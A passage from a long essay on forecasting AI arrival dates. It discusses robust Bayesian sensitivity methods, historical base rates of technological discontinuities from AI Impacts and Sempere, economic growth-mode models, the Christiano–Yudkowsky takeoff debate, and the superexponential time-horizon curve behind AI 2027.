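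*Applying Non-parametric Robust Bayesian Analysis to Non-Opinionated Judicial Neutrality*, by Kadane, Moreno and colleagues, restricts the class of priors for a real lawsuit. A company had laid off staff in four waves, and all 18 employees laid off in the first were over 40. The statisticians wanted priors that a neutral judge might hold about age discrimination, and they first tried all symmetric priors with a single peak at "no effect". This class was too broad because it included priors so concentrated around "no effect" that the probability of discrimination stayed at one half, whatever the company did. They then required each prior to give at least a minimum probability to every possible pattern of layoffs. With this requirement, the conclusions held across the class, and changing the minimum by a factor of ten or a hundred hardly affected them. In AI forecasting, the same rule would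 exclude a prior so concentrated on exponential growth that it gives some possible results almost no probability.

Owhadi and Scovel describe a drawback of such restrictions in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2015). A strong constraint on the probability of the data makes the method robust but prevents it from learning, and relaxing the constraint enough to allow learning makes the answers brittle. The table of bounds shows the same trade-off. Where no alternative can fit better than the base model, the range is narrow, but no evidence could persuade the forecaster that an alternative is right.

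### Small changes and power-scaling

The analyses so far are global, meaning that they search a whole class of priors. A local analysis measures how fast the answer changes as the prior begins to change. For contamination by a particular q, the rate at ε = 0 is

dP(A)/dε = B[Q(A) − P₀(A)]

An alternative therefore matters if it fits the data well and predicts something different. If the base probability is 10% and an alternative makes A certain and fits five times better, the rate is 4.5, so each percentage point of doubt adds about 4.5 points to the forecast. This linear estimate is accurate at an ε of 0.01, where it gives 14.5% and the exact figure is 14.3%. At an ε of 0.1 it gives 55%, well above the exact 42%.

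Derivatives are most useful for finding which assumptions deserve attention. *Local Robustness And Influence* uses them to identify the part of a prior that most influences the posterior range. An AI forecaster could use them to decide whether to spend the next month studying *d*, the current doubling time or the chance of a plateau.

*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) presents a local method for routine use. The method raises the prior to a power α close to 1 and checks how the posterior changes. An α above 1 strengthens the prior, and an α below 1 weakens it. For a normal prior, doubling α divides the standard deviation by √2. The method also raises the likelihood to a power, which is roughly like adding or removing observations.

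The method rarely requires the analyst to fit the model again. Bayesian software usually produces a large sample of parameter values from the posterior, and multiplying the weight of each value θ by p(θ)^(α − 1) gives the sample that the scaled prior would have produced. If *h* is the quantity of interest, its average changes at a rate of

ln 2 × Cov(ln p(θ), *h*(θ))

for each doubling of α, starting from α = 1. Suppose *h* is 1 in runs where AI arrives by 2030 and 0 in the others. If the early arrivals come mostly from parameter values that the prior considers unlikely, the covariance is negative, and a stronger prior would make early arrival less probable.

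Comparing the effects of scaling the prior and scaling the likelihood helps to explain why a result is sensitive. If the result changes only when the likelihood is scaled, the data dominate. If it changes in both cases, the prior and the data probably conflict. If it changes with the prior and much less with the likelihood, the data are weak. Kallioinen and colleagues illustrate weak data with a researcher who expects a rare event in about one case in 1,000 and then observes 100 cases without one. Forecasters who estimate the frequency of breaks from a few years of AI progress have similarly weak data.

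Power-scaling can also expose a prior that is stronger than its author intended. In one case study, Kallioinen and colleagues predicted body fat from 13 measurements, with the same prior on every coefficient. Wrist circumference varies far less between people than abdomen circumference does, so the prior was unintentionally tight for the wrist coefficient. Rescaling the prior moved that coefficient's estimate from −1.45 to −1.86. A prior on *d* could cause a similar problem. Even a standard deviation of 0.05 around 1 compounds into a wide range. After twenty steps, a doubling takes 36% of today's effort if *d* is 0.95 and 265% if it is 1.05.

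Kallioinen and colleagues advise against adjusting priors until the sensitivity warnings disappear, and say that a prior based on real knowledge may be worth keeping even if the result is sensitive to it. The AI 2027 author who gave acceleration a 50% weight for conceptual reasons could keep that weight despite such a warning, as long as readers knew that it did not come from the data.

Power-scaling would not detect the forecast's sensitivity to that weight. Applied to two scenarios with weights *w* and 1 − *w*, it turns *w* into *w*^α / (*w*^α + (1 − *w*)^α). A weight of 10% becomes 25% when α is 0.5 and 1.2% when α is 2. A weight of 50% stays at 50% for every α, so the test would show no sensitivity, even though choosing one curve over the other moved the AI 2027 date by 20 months. A weight of zero doesn't change either. A forecaster therefore has to vary the weights on scenarios directly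 and keep power-scaling for continuous parameters.

Scaling the likelihood has a further limit in hierarchical models that learn about future breaks from past ones. It is like changing the number of observations within each group, so if the groups are the regimes between breaks, doubling α is like measuring each regime more often. It doesn't show what the forecaster would learn from another break, which is usually more important.

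### Imprecise probability

Pericchi distinguishes two ways of understanding a set of priors. One is that each prior is a reasonable opinion, and the forecaster hasn't determined which is best. The other, which Peter Walley developed most fully in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, is that the set as a whole describes the forecaster's belief, and the individual priors have no special meaning. The lowest and highest probabilities in the set are called the lower and upper probability. Pericchi credits Walley with proving that people can behave coherently without assigning precise probabilities.

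A forecaster whose probability range for AI arriving by 2030 is 9% to 19% would pay up to 9 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if AI arrives by then, would sell the ticket for 19 cents or more, and would decline to trade at prices in between. On Walley's view, this range is a complete forecast. Someone who has seen little evidence about breaks can report a wide range without inventing a precise weight.

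New information can widen a range of probabilities whatever the information turns out to be, a disconcerting property that Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) examine in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*. Suppose someone flips a coin twice, and each flip has a 50% chance of heads, but nobody knows whether the flips are related. Before the first flip, the probability of heads on the second is 50%. Once the first result is known, that probability could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the second flip might always match the first or always differ from it. The same could happen to a forecaster who doesn't know whether a high score on a new benchmark reflects general progress or narrow training for that benchmark. Whether the score is high or low, it could leave the range for arrival by 2030 wider than before.

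In a comment printed with the paper, Constantinos Goutis argued that dilation only reveals existing uncertainty, since the relation between the two events was always unknown. Wasserman and Seidenfeld found that dilation can occur with epsilon-contamination, but they had no measure of how often it affects the events people care about. They advised robust Bayesians neither to worry about it yet nor to dismiss it.

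### The chance that the argument is wrong

The value of ε has looked arbitrary so far. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to interpret it. A calculation gives the probability of an event X only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If S means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | S)P(S) + P(X | not S)P(not S)

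This is epsilon-contamination, where ε is the chance that the argument is flawed and q is what one should believe if it is. The main example in *Probing the Improbable* is a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

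Ord and colleagues point out that the correction matters little for moderate probabilities. With small values of ε, it might change 10% to 10.001%. A much larger ε is probably appropriate for AI forecasts, but the correction still matters most for extreme probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a forecast's argument is flawed, and a 5% chance of arrival by 2028 if it is. A forecast of 10% becomes 9.5%, while a forecast of 0.1% becomes 0.59%, nearly six times as high. The correction lowers forecasts near certainty. If the model gives a 99% chance of arrival by 2040, and the chance is 60% if the argument is flawed, the probability that AI has not arrived by then rises from 1% to about 5%. A forecaster who neglects model error will therefore mostly understate the chances of early arrival and long delay.

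To estimate ε, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and multiply the chances that each is adequate. In an AI forecast, the theory might be that past trends in ability are a guide to future ones, the model might be an accelerating curve fitted to time horizons, and the calculation would be the code. If a forecaster gives the theory a 90% chance of being adequate, the model 80% if the theory is right, and the calculation 98%, the argument has a 71% chance of being sound, and ε is 29%. These numbers are invented, but even a cautious estimate of ε would be far above one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all received the scrutiny of top journals, and they treat retraction rates as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. They also describe a significant flaw in a particle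 collider's safety argument that went unnoticed for the collider's first five years of operation.

This interpretation also affects which bounds apply. A forecaster who judges that an argument has a 10% chance of being flawed has usually already considered how well it fits the data. In that case the 10% is ε′, the share after updating, so a base probability of 10% gives a range of 9% to 19%. Applying the factor of five from the worked example to it would count the data twice.

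Independent arguments can reduce ε. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. AI forecasts are rarely independent because many rely on the same time horizon measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasts.

### Objections to reporting a range

A range can be too wide to be useful. Pericchi admits that the class of all priors usually gives bounds of 0 and 1, and a forecast of "between 3% and 72%" isn't much help to someone planning for 2030. Kadane and colleagues reply that a wide range still shows which features of the prior the conclusion depends on, and so what to discuss next. A range can also distinguish firm conclusions from weak ones. They cite a study by Greenhouse and Wasserman, who applied epsilon-contamination with arbitrary q to two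 clinical trials. The decision to stop a cancer trial held up, while the case for stopping a trial of ECMO, a form of artificial breathing support, was less clear. A single prior would have given one number for each trial, without showing how much that number depended on the prior.

The class of priors is also a choice, and a forecaster can make a result look robust by keeping the class small. There is no technical fix for this, but a class is easier to inspect than a single weight, and people who disagree about the weight can often accept the same class. For example, a class of weights on acceleration from 5% to 50% includes the views of both Hilton and the AI 2027 author. In the invented example from the previous section, this class gives a 6% to 39% chance of arrival by 2030. Someone who thinks a weight of 80% is reasonable can see that the class excludes it.

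A strict Bayesian would object to giving a range at all. If several priors are reasonable, some are presumably more reasonable than others, so the forecaster should give each a probability and average them. If every weight from 5% to 50% is equally plausible, the average weight is 27.5%, and the chance of arrival by 2030 is 22%. Wasserman and Seidenfeld describe a related view, in which the ideal is a single precise probability and a set of probabilities only shows that the forecaster hasn't finished specifying it. They also describe Walley's alternative, in which there may be nothing further to specify.

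The averaging argument is sound for a forecaster who has to place a bet and holds a distribution over the weights. However, there is no more evidence for treating all weights between 5% and 50% as equally plausible than there was for the original weight. Averaging also hides the disagreement from readers, who may have good reasons to prefer one end of the range. A public forecast can report both the 22% average, which is useful for betting, and the 6% to 39% range, which shows how much the forecast depends on the weight.

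### Changing one parameter at a time

Many forecasts come with a simpler check, in which the forecaster changes one parameter, holds the others at their central values and records how far the date moves. This check is easy to understand, but it misses the effect of changing several parameters together. The accelerating curve described earlier, with a first doubling time *T* of 4 months and a *d* of 0.9, reaches infinity after 40 months. Raising *T* to 6 months gives 60 months, and raising *d* to 0.95 instead gives 80. Making both changes gives 120 months, which is 40 months later than the latest date the one-at-a-time check would find.

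Such a check also ignores how well the new settings fit the data. The recent pace of progress constrains *T* and *d* jointly, so changing *d* alone may produce a curve that past results make implausible, while changing both might produce one that fits well. A robust Bayesian analysis weights every combination by its likelihood. It can also include alternatives outside the model, such as a plateau, which an accelerating curve can't produce with any parameter values.

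Changing *d* or switching to a pure exponential shifts the AI Futures Model's forecast by five years or more, but these checks are simpler than a full robust Bayesian analysis. Ruggeri would class them as informal sensitivity analysis, which compares a few priors. Kallioinen and colleagues note that published Bayesian studies seldom report any sensitivity analysis, so the lack of a full one here is not unusual.

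A fuller analysis would not need much more computing. A forecaster who has saved several thousand runs of a simulation can give each run a new weight, equal to its probability under the new prior divided by its probability under the old one. The forecaster can then recalculate the forecast for hundreds of priors without running the simulation again. The results become unreliable when a few runs receive most of the weight, and Kallioinen and colleagues use a version of the technique that includes a check for this problem. Reweighting also can't add scenarios missing from the original runs, so if no run contains a plateau, the forecaster has to simulate some that do.

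## Estimating the weight from the history of technology

Robust analysis measures how much a forecast depends on the weight given to a break, but it doesn't set that weight. Forecasters can estimate it from the history of other technologies. If ships, bridges and explosives rarely improved in jumps, a forecaster has a reason to start with a low weight for AI and to want good arguments before raising it.

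AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, made a detailed attempt to count such jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last updated substantially in 2020. Kokotajlo was one of the investigation's four main authors.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so subtracting the five years that passed gives a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts records discontinuities of more than 10 years and calls those of at least 100 years large. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it, which is a different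 sense of "robust" from the one in robust Bayesian analysis.

The old rate depends on the curve fitted to the earlier points. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* assumes a straight line or an exponential unless the data very clearly had some other shape. The choice can matter a lot. Korzekwa's *Description vs simulated prediction* (2020) gives the figures for the George Washington Bridge. From 1826 to 1929 the record span of a suspension bridge rose from 176 to 564 metres, or 3.8 metres a year, and in 1931 the new bridge added more than 500 metres. On a straight line, 500 metres is a jump of about 130 years. On an exponential through the same two records, which grows by 1.1% a year, the jump is about 54 years and no longer counts as large.

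A steeper baseline can remove a discontinuity almost entirely. The nineteenth-century steamship SS Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no full series for the largest ships, so it compared the Great Eastern with British warships and found a discontinuity of about 400 years. But *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) points out that warship size had been following something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. A forecaster who already expects superexponential growth will therefore find fewer jumps in the same record. The hyperbola did not predict later ship sizes well, since it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a larger ship.

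Hindsight also affects the measured size of a discontinuity. When aeroplanes first crossed the Atlantic, nobody could tell whether steamships had been getting faster linearly or exponentially. Later voyages showed that the trend was linear, which makes the first flight equal to about 500 years of steamship progress. Korzekwa notes that a forecaster at the time who took the trend to be exponential would have been wrong by much less.

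### Ten large discontinuities

The researchers gathered about 90 suggestions by asking on social media, searching for images of graphs with abrupt changes and offering a bounty. They completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends, of which 20 (53%) had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. Grace's post opens with 37 trends, but its summary and the main page both give 38, which fits the published percentages.

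AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities, which came from 63 events. Ten of these events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the Great Eastern
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the first nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
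- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic superconductor, YBa₂Cu₃O₇

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contain at least one of these large, robust discontinuities. The researchers looked for cases that seemed likely to contain a jump, so the figure does not estimate how often technologies jump in general. They call it a loose upper bound on the frequency in similar trends. But they studied several trends only over short periods and may have missed discontinuities outside them, which would make the figure too low. Grace, who had expected very few, concluded that large discontinuities are more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

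The kind of measure made a large difference. AI Impacts distinguishes features, such as a ship's size, from performance measures, which come close to capturing the purpose of the activity.

| Kind of measure | Trends | With a discontinuity of 10+ years | With one of 100+ years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Performance of a product | 6 | 2 | 0 |
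| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index are meant to measure overall performance, so the third row is probably a better guide to them than the first. But six trends is a very small sample. AI Impacts also studied two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition errors, and found no jump equal to ten years of progress in either. For image recognition, it had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

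Even a single invention can produce a jump in one measure but not in another. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was still far faster than a ship for a 140-character message, the length AI Impacts chose, but slower for messages over about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, yet AI Impacts found no clear improvement in destruction per dollar.

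Some of the jumps were also more predictable than their size suggests. Aeroplanes improved in speed and range for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. When one finally could, the record reflected all the earlier gains in speed at once. Grace argues that someone watching rockets improve faster than planes could likewise have predicted the jump from intercontinental missiles. The second telegraph cable was nearly as large a discontinuity as the first, but it performed about as well as other good cables of its day, so the uncertainty was mostly about when somebody would pay to lay it. The count therefore includes jumps that a well-informed forecaster might have expected, and for those the details of the case are a better guide than a general base rate.

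Lasting changes of slope were at least as common as large jumps. The rate of progress appeared to change sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the change and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Grace warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds up, a forecaster who sees AI jump should also raise the probability of faster progress afterwards, instead of only shifting the old trend forward.

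### Ten years is a long time in AI

A threshold in calendar years suits slow technologies. In METR's original trend, the time horizon doubles every seven months, so ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, a roughly 145,000-fold increase. A sudden tenfold rise in the time horizon would equal only 23 months of progress, so AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity.

The investigation therefore counts events far more extreme than most of the breaks that matter to an AI forecast. The low rate of such events is a good reason to doubt a forecast that requires a century of progress all at once. But the investigation gives no rate for jumps worth a year or two of progress, which could be much more frequent. Grace lists the distribution of smaller steps among the questions still to study. With that distribution, a forecaster could estimate how often a step of any given size occurs.

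### A less selective sample

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a list of Wikipedia articles on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. Relying mostly on those articles, he judged that 19 of the technologies had plausibly had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, a rate of 24% across the 50 technologies.

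That is lower than AI Impacts' 32%, but it comes from a sample that nobody chose for its jumps, so it can serve as a prior and not just as an upper bound. However, it rests on one person's quick judgements, and Sempere suspected that his interest in discontinuities might lead him to see too many. For example, he counted Gutenberg's printing press as a big one. AI Impacts found that book production went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43, but did not find a robust jump. The real price of books fell sharply after the press, as it had when paper replaced parchment.

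To compare the two studies, Sempere guessed that a third of his 12 big discontinuities would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust ones, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that AI Impacts' 32% and Sempere's 24% come from different stages of a selection process. AI Impacts started with promising candidates and asked how many held up, while Sempere started with technologies in general and asked how many were promising. AI Impacts had already investigated seven of the technologies that Sempere listed as having a big discontinuity and had confirmed three, so about 42% might be a better estimate than a third. Applying that share to the 24% gives about 10%.

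The researcher's second point is a reason to lower the rate for a single technology. Some entries on the list are as broad as robotics and others as narrow as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so it could easily have a discontinuity somewhere even if each of them rarely jumps. Whether AI is one technology or a broad field is a matter of judgement. If it is a field, the higher rate may be right, but it would then include jumps in areas of AI that hardly affect a forecast, such as cancer diagnosis. Sempere found big discontinuities in 24% of the broad categories in his data and 24% of the narrow ones, but with only 12 cases in all, this is weak evidence that breadth doesn't matter.

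Both rates also cover a technology's whole history, but a forecaster may want the probability of a jump near a particular point, such as the first AI that matches human experts. Someone can accept a 24% chance of a big discontinuity at some time and still think the chance of one near that point is a few percent or less.

### From a share of technologies to a chance per year

To use such a figure in a forecast with a target date, the forecaster has to convert it to a yearly rate, which depends heavily on the start date and the technologies included. Counting from the first mention of each technology in Sempere's list, the average wait for a big discontinuity is 1,055 years, or about 0.1% a year. It drops to 88 years, or 1.1% a year, if printing is left out and counting starts in 1750, or when the technology appeared if that was later.

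The second figure is too high for a technology picked at random, because it averages only over those that had a big discontinuity. To include the 38 technologies without one, we can assume that each has gone 150 years without a big discontinuity and that every technology has the same constant yearly chance of one. The 11 remaining discontinuities took a total of 969 years to occur, and the other 38 technologies add 5,700 years. Eleven events in 6,669 years is 0.16% a year, or 0.8% over five years. The 150 years is a guess, but halving it raises the yearly rate only to 0.29%.

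AI Impacts' data also give very different answers, depending on how the rate of discontinuities is calculated. Averaging the rates for its separate trends gives 0.1% a year. Pooling all the years in all the trends gives 0.02%, because a few trends contribute thousands of years with poor data. On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large, robust discontinuities. If AI set four new records a year, each with that chance of being one, the chance of at least one in five years would be 25%.

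| Method | Chance per year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, all years pooled | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| AI Impacts, average over trends | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Sempere, all technologies, with the assumptions above | 0.16% | 0.8% |
| Sempere, only technologies that had a big discontinuity | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| AI Impacts, by data point, four records a year | 5.5% | 25% |

The rows differ in what they count as a jump, but most of the spread comes from which technologies they include and whether they count jumps per data point or per calendar year. In the invented example from earlier, where a break moves the expected arrival from 2036 to 2029, the top row gives a 2% chance of arrival by 2030 and the bottom row gives 20%. Counting by data point makes sense if each new system is a fresh chance of a jump, but it probably overstates the chance for AI, where developers release many models that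 differ only slightly. Counting by calendar year probably understates it, because a year of AI research now includes far more work than a year of cathedral building did.

For AI, Sempere used his judgement to adjust his own base rate. He suggested a 30% chance that AI ever has a large, robust discontinuity and, if it does, a 2% chance of it happening in any given year. Together these give about 3% over five years. He described the adjustment as unprincipled and expected to change it with more thought.

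### Economic growth as a second reference class

A forecaster who thinks AI will transform the whole economy might prefer to compare it with earlier transformations of the economy. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits estimates of world output over two million years, 54 data points in all, with a few exponentials that take over from one another. To combine an old mode *x* with a new mode *y*, he uses

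C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where *a* sets how sharp the transition is. At *a* = 1 the two modes simply add up, and as *a* grows, the economy switches more abruptly to whichever is larger. The best fit has three modes. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it will eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. The switch to farming was sharp (*a* = 2.4), while the switch to industry has been very gradual (*a* = 0.094).

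Hanson then asks what a further mode would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. He assumes that the speed-up at each transition and the amount of growth between transitions come from fixed distributions. Pesaran and colleagues draw each regime's parameters directly, whereas Hanson draws the ratio between one mode and the next, and because every past ratio was a speed-up, his method predicts another.

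The size of the predicted speed-up depends heavily on which curve is fitted to past growth. A fit with three growth modes predicts that the next doubling time will be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. A simple sum of four exponentials fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%, but predicts a doubling time between 0.05 and 4 years. The abstract of Hanson's final version gives a doubling time "measured in days, not years". The estimates in weeks are based on only three past speed-ups and the wider range on four, counting the change from the growth of animal brains to human hunting.

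*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) covers much the same history, modeling world output since at least 10,000 BCE as one continuous random process whose expected growth rate rises with output. Because the model includes random shocks, a few decades of slow growth don't refute it. The fitted model makes an explosion of output all but inevitable, with a median date of 2047. Roodman takes this less as a prediction than as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than recent growth suggests. Hanson had earlier tried a plain hyperbola without such shocks, which had an average error of 10% and reached infinite output in 2004.

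Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* leaves open whether growth has accelerated continuously or moved through separate modes. The answer determines what counts as a break. Explosive growth from AI would be a break on Hanson's account, because it would be a new mode, but on Roodman's it would continue a ten-thousand-year trend, and the steady growth that economists usually expect would be the departure from that trend. Roodman points out in an essay for Open Philanthropy that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, though he adds that nobody can be sure the current one will.

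The unit used to measure time matters even more here than it did for technologies. Two changes of growth mode in two million years gives a chance of one in a million per year. Two changes in roughly 26 doublings of output gives about 8% per doubling. Hanson put the doubling time at about 15 years when he wrote, so the second method gives a yearly chance of around 0.5%, some five thousand times the first figure. Neither estimate justifies a weight of zero. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* makes a modest version of this argument, that past increases in the pace of growth justify giving some probability to another, even if one trusts no particular model of why they happened.

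### Reasons to leave the base rate

AI may be unusual, so base rates are only a starting point. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) reviews the arguments that AI is unusual and finds none that would lift it clearly above an "extremely low base rate for all technologies". It calls the question open because many people who have thought about it disagree. AI Impacts had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years at the time, so "extremely low" now looks too strong, but the review's replies to the individual arguments don't depend on the exact rate.

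Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects a sudden jump in AI ability, and bases this partly on a comparison between humans and apes. The two are close evolutionary relatives with broadly similar brains, but only humans build rockets. If a modest change in brains made such a large difference in ability, a modest improvement in AI might do the same.

AI Impacts replies that evolution was selecting for short-term survival and reproduction, not for rocket building or science, and early humans may not have been dramatically better than their relatives at surviving and reproducing. AI developers work directly on the abilities they want, so they should get useful but inferior versions first. Much of humans' success may also come from language, which let them accumulate other people's discoveries, rather than from the power of individual brains. This reply weakens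 the comparison but doesn't refute it. AI Impacts says it would reconsider if individual humans proved radically better than apes at something evolution had been selecting for all along.

In a 2021 conversation, Richard Ngo asked Eliezer Yudkowsky whether the shallow abilities of GPT-3, an early large language model, counted against Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky granted that they were some evidence for Dario Amodei's view, which he considered close to that of Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual progress. Christiano's view predicts intermediate steps such as a model with patchy but real abilities.

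Another argument is that AI research lacks some key insight. If general intelligence depends on one fairly simple algorithm, finding it could produce a jump. If researchers already have that algorithm, they mostly need to run it on more hardware, and progress should be smoother. AI Impacts objects that people have invented many simple things without causing large discontinuities, so simplicity alone can't justify placing a high weight on a discontinuity. That would require evidence that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

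AI Impacts also says it would expect more jumps if AI had already produced a substantial one on a measure that people had been trying to improve. The mathematical results of 2026, an obvious candidate, arrived only about two years ahead of Brown's informal trend, whereas AI Impacts requires ten years for a substantial jump. Epoch's index for mathematics also did not accelerate.

### Competition and investment

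The main argument for a weight below the base rate is that economic value should progress more smoothly than technical measures, as AI Impacts expects. Suppose that current guns fire at 100 metres per second, and that a gun firing at just over 500 would be a hundred times more valuable than one firing at just under 500. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build the faster gun. Its speed might jump, but it would also cost far more, so buyers would see no comparable jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern. The investigation also found no discontinuities in its three measures of overall value, although value was hard to measure and it may have missed some.

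Christiano applies the same idea to AI. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. He and Yudkowsky agree that superintelligence would change the world quickly. In their conversation about the essay, they disagree mainly about what happens before superintelligence exists. Christiano says that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because weaker AI systems would already be speeding up the economy. Yudkowsky objects that this wording is disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to be further from the present.

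Sempere counted the Wright brothers' aeroplane as a big discontinuity, and two people with a small workshop did achieve something new. In a later discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano argued that the aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and that flight turned into an industry along the way. He thought this was closely connected to why so few people had been working on it. If he is right, jumps should be common in neglected fields and rare in crowded ones, and AI is now very crowded.

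Christiano's rule is hard to apply because it depends on which field is called crowded. In 1903, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many were working on balloons and airships. If a small group found a new route to powerful AI, someone could say afterwards that AI had been crowded but that route had not. The rule would then fit any outcome, so it couldn't help set a weight beforehand. Claims of smooth progress have a similar problem. The measure has to be chosen in advance, because a determined person can usually find one that rose steadily through a dramatic event.

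Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky name events that he thought 20% likely and Christiano thought only 5% likely, and that they then see how many happened. If the events are independent and none of five occurs, the Bayes factor is about 2.4 in Christiano's favour, which would move an undecided observer from 50% to 70%. If exactly one occurs, the factor is 2.0 in Yudkowsky's favour. Five such forecasts are weak evidence, but they concern AI directly, and a forecaster can repeat the exercise every year without deciding whether AI is more like a bridge or an industrial revolution.

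## The accelerating curve in the AI 2027 and AI Futures models

The history of technology offers some guidance on sudden jumps, but the best-known AI forecasts depend on a time horizon that grows along an ever-steeper curve until it reaches infinity. The forecasters gave this curve a 40% to 45% probability in April 2025, and one of them now gives superexponential growth about 90%. They base these estimates more on what a very long time horizon would mean than on how often other technologies have accelerated.

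### The April 2025 model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) contains the calculation behind the early dates in *AI 2027*. It predicts when a superhuman coder will arrive. A company with this AI could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The simpler of AI 2027's two methods extends METR's time horizons until they are long enough for a superhuman coder. It starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. The 4.5-month figure is a compromise between METR's two trends, which have doubling times of about 7 and 3.5 months.

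Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to subexponential growth. Jurkovic chose 50%, 40% and 10%. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last on the superexponential curve and 10% more on the subexponential curve. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 interview, Lifland said he had thought that growth should probably be superexponential, but he gave exponential growth similar weight because he wasn't sure the data supported his view and other people disagreed.

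With *T* for the first doubling time and *d* for the doubling difficulty factor, as before, *n* doublings take

T + dT + d²T + … + dⁿ⁻¹T = T(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

With *T* at 4.5 months and *d* at 0.9, the limit of T/(1 − d) is 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. The write-up gives no equation for the horizon itself, but the pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, derived one. With these values it comes to

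H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

where *t* is in months. After 45 months the formula produces complex numbers, which mean nothing as lengths of tasks.

Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder needs a 10-year horizon. The model counts working time, so this is 20,000 hours, or about 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes. Jurkovic's estimate was 1.5 months of work, about 9.9 doublings from the same starting point. The table gives the months needed to reach each target, before AI speeds up any research. The last column is for a target 1,000 times as long as Lifland's.

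| Curve | 1.5 months of work | 10 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential (*d* = 0.9) | 29 | 37 | 42 |
| Exponential (*d* = 1) | 45 | 73 | 118 |
| Subexponential (*d* = 1.1) | 71 | 168 | 504 |

Making the target horizon 1,000 times longer adds 45 months to the forecast on the exponential curve and only 5 on the superexponential one. Nobody knows what horizon a superhuman coder needs, and Lifland's 80% interval runs from one month to 1,200 years. The exponential curve reaches that range in 42 to 104 months, and the superexponential curve reaches it in 28 to 41. The dispute over the target therefore matters much more to someone who prefers the exponential than to someone who is confident in acceleration.

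The method then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies' internal models are better than their released ones. It also accounts for AI speeding up research on all three curves. At median parameters, this speedup roughly halves the remaining time, giving the dates of January 2027 and September 2028 mentioned earlier. The gap between the two curves shrinks from 36 months to 20, since faster research saves more months on the longer path. In Lifland's full simulation, which also varies the parameters, the median was August 2027.

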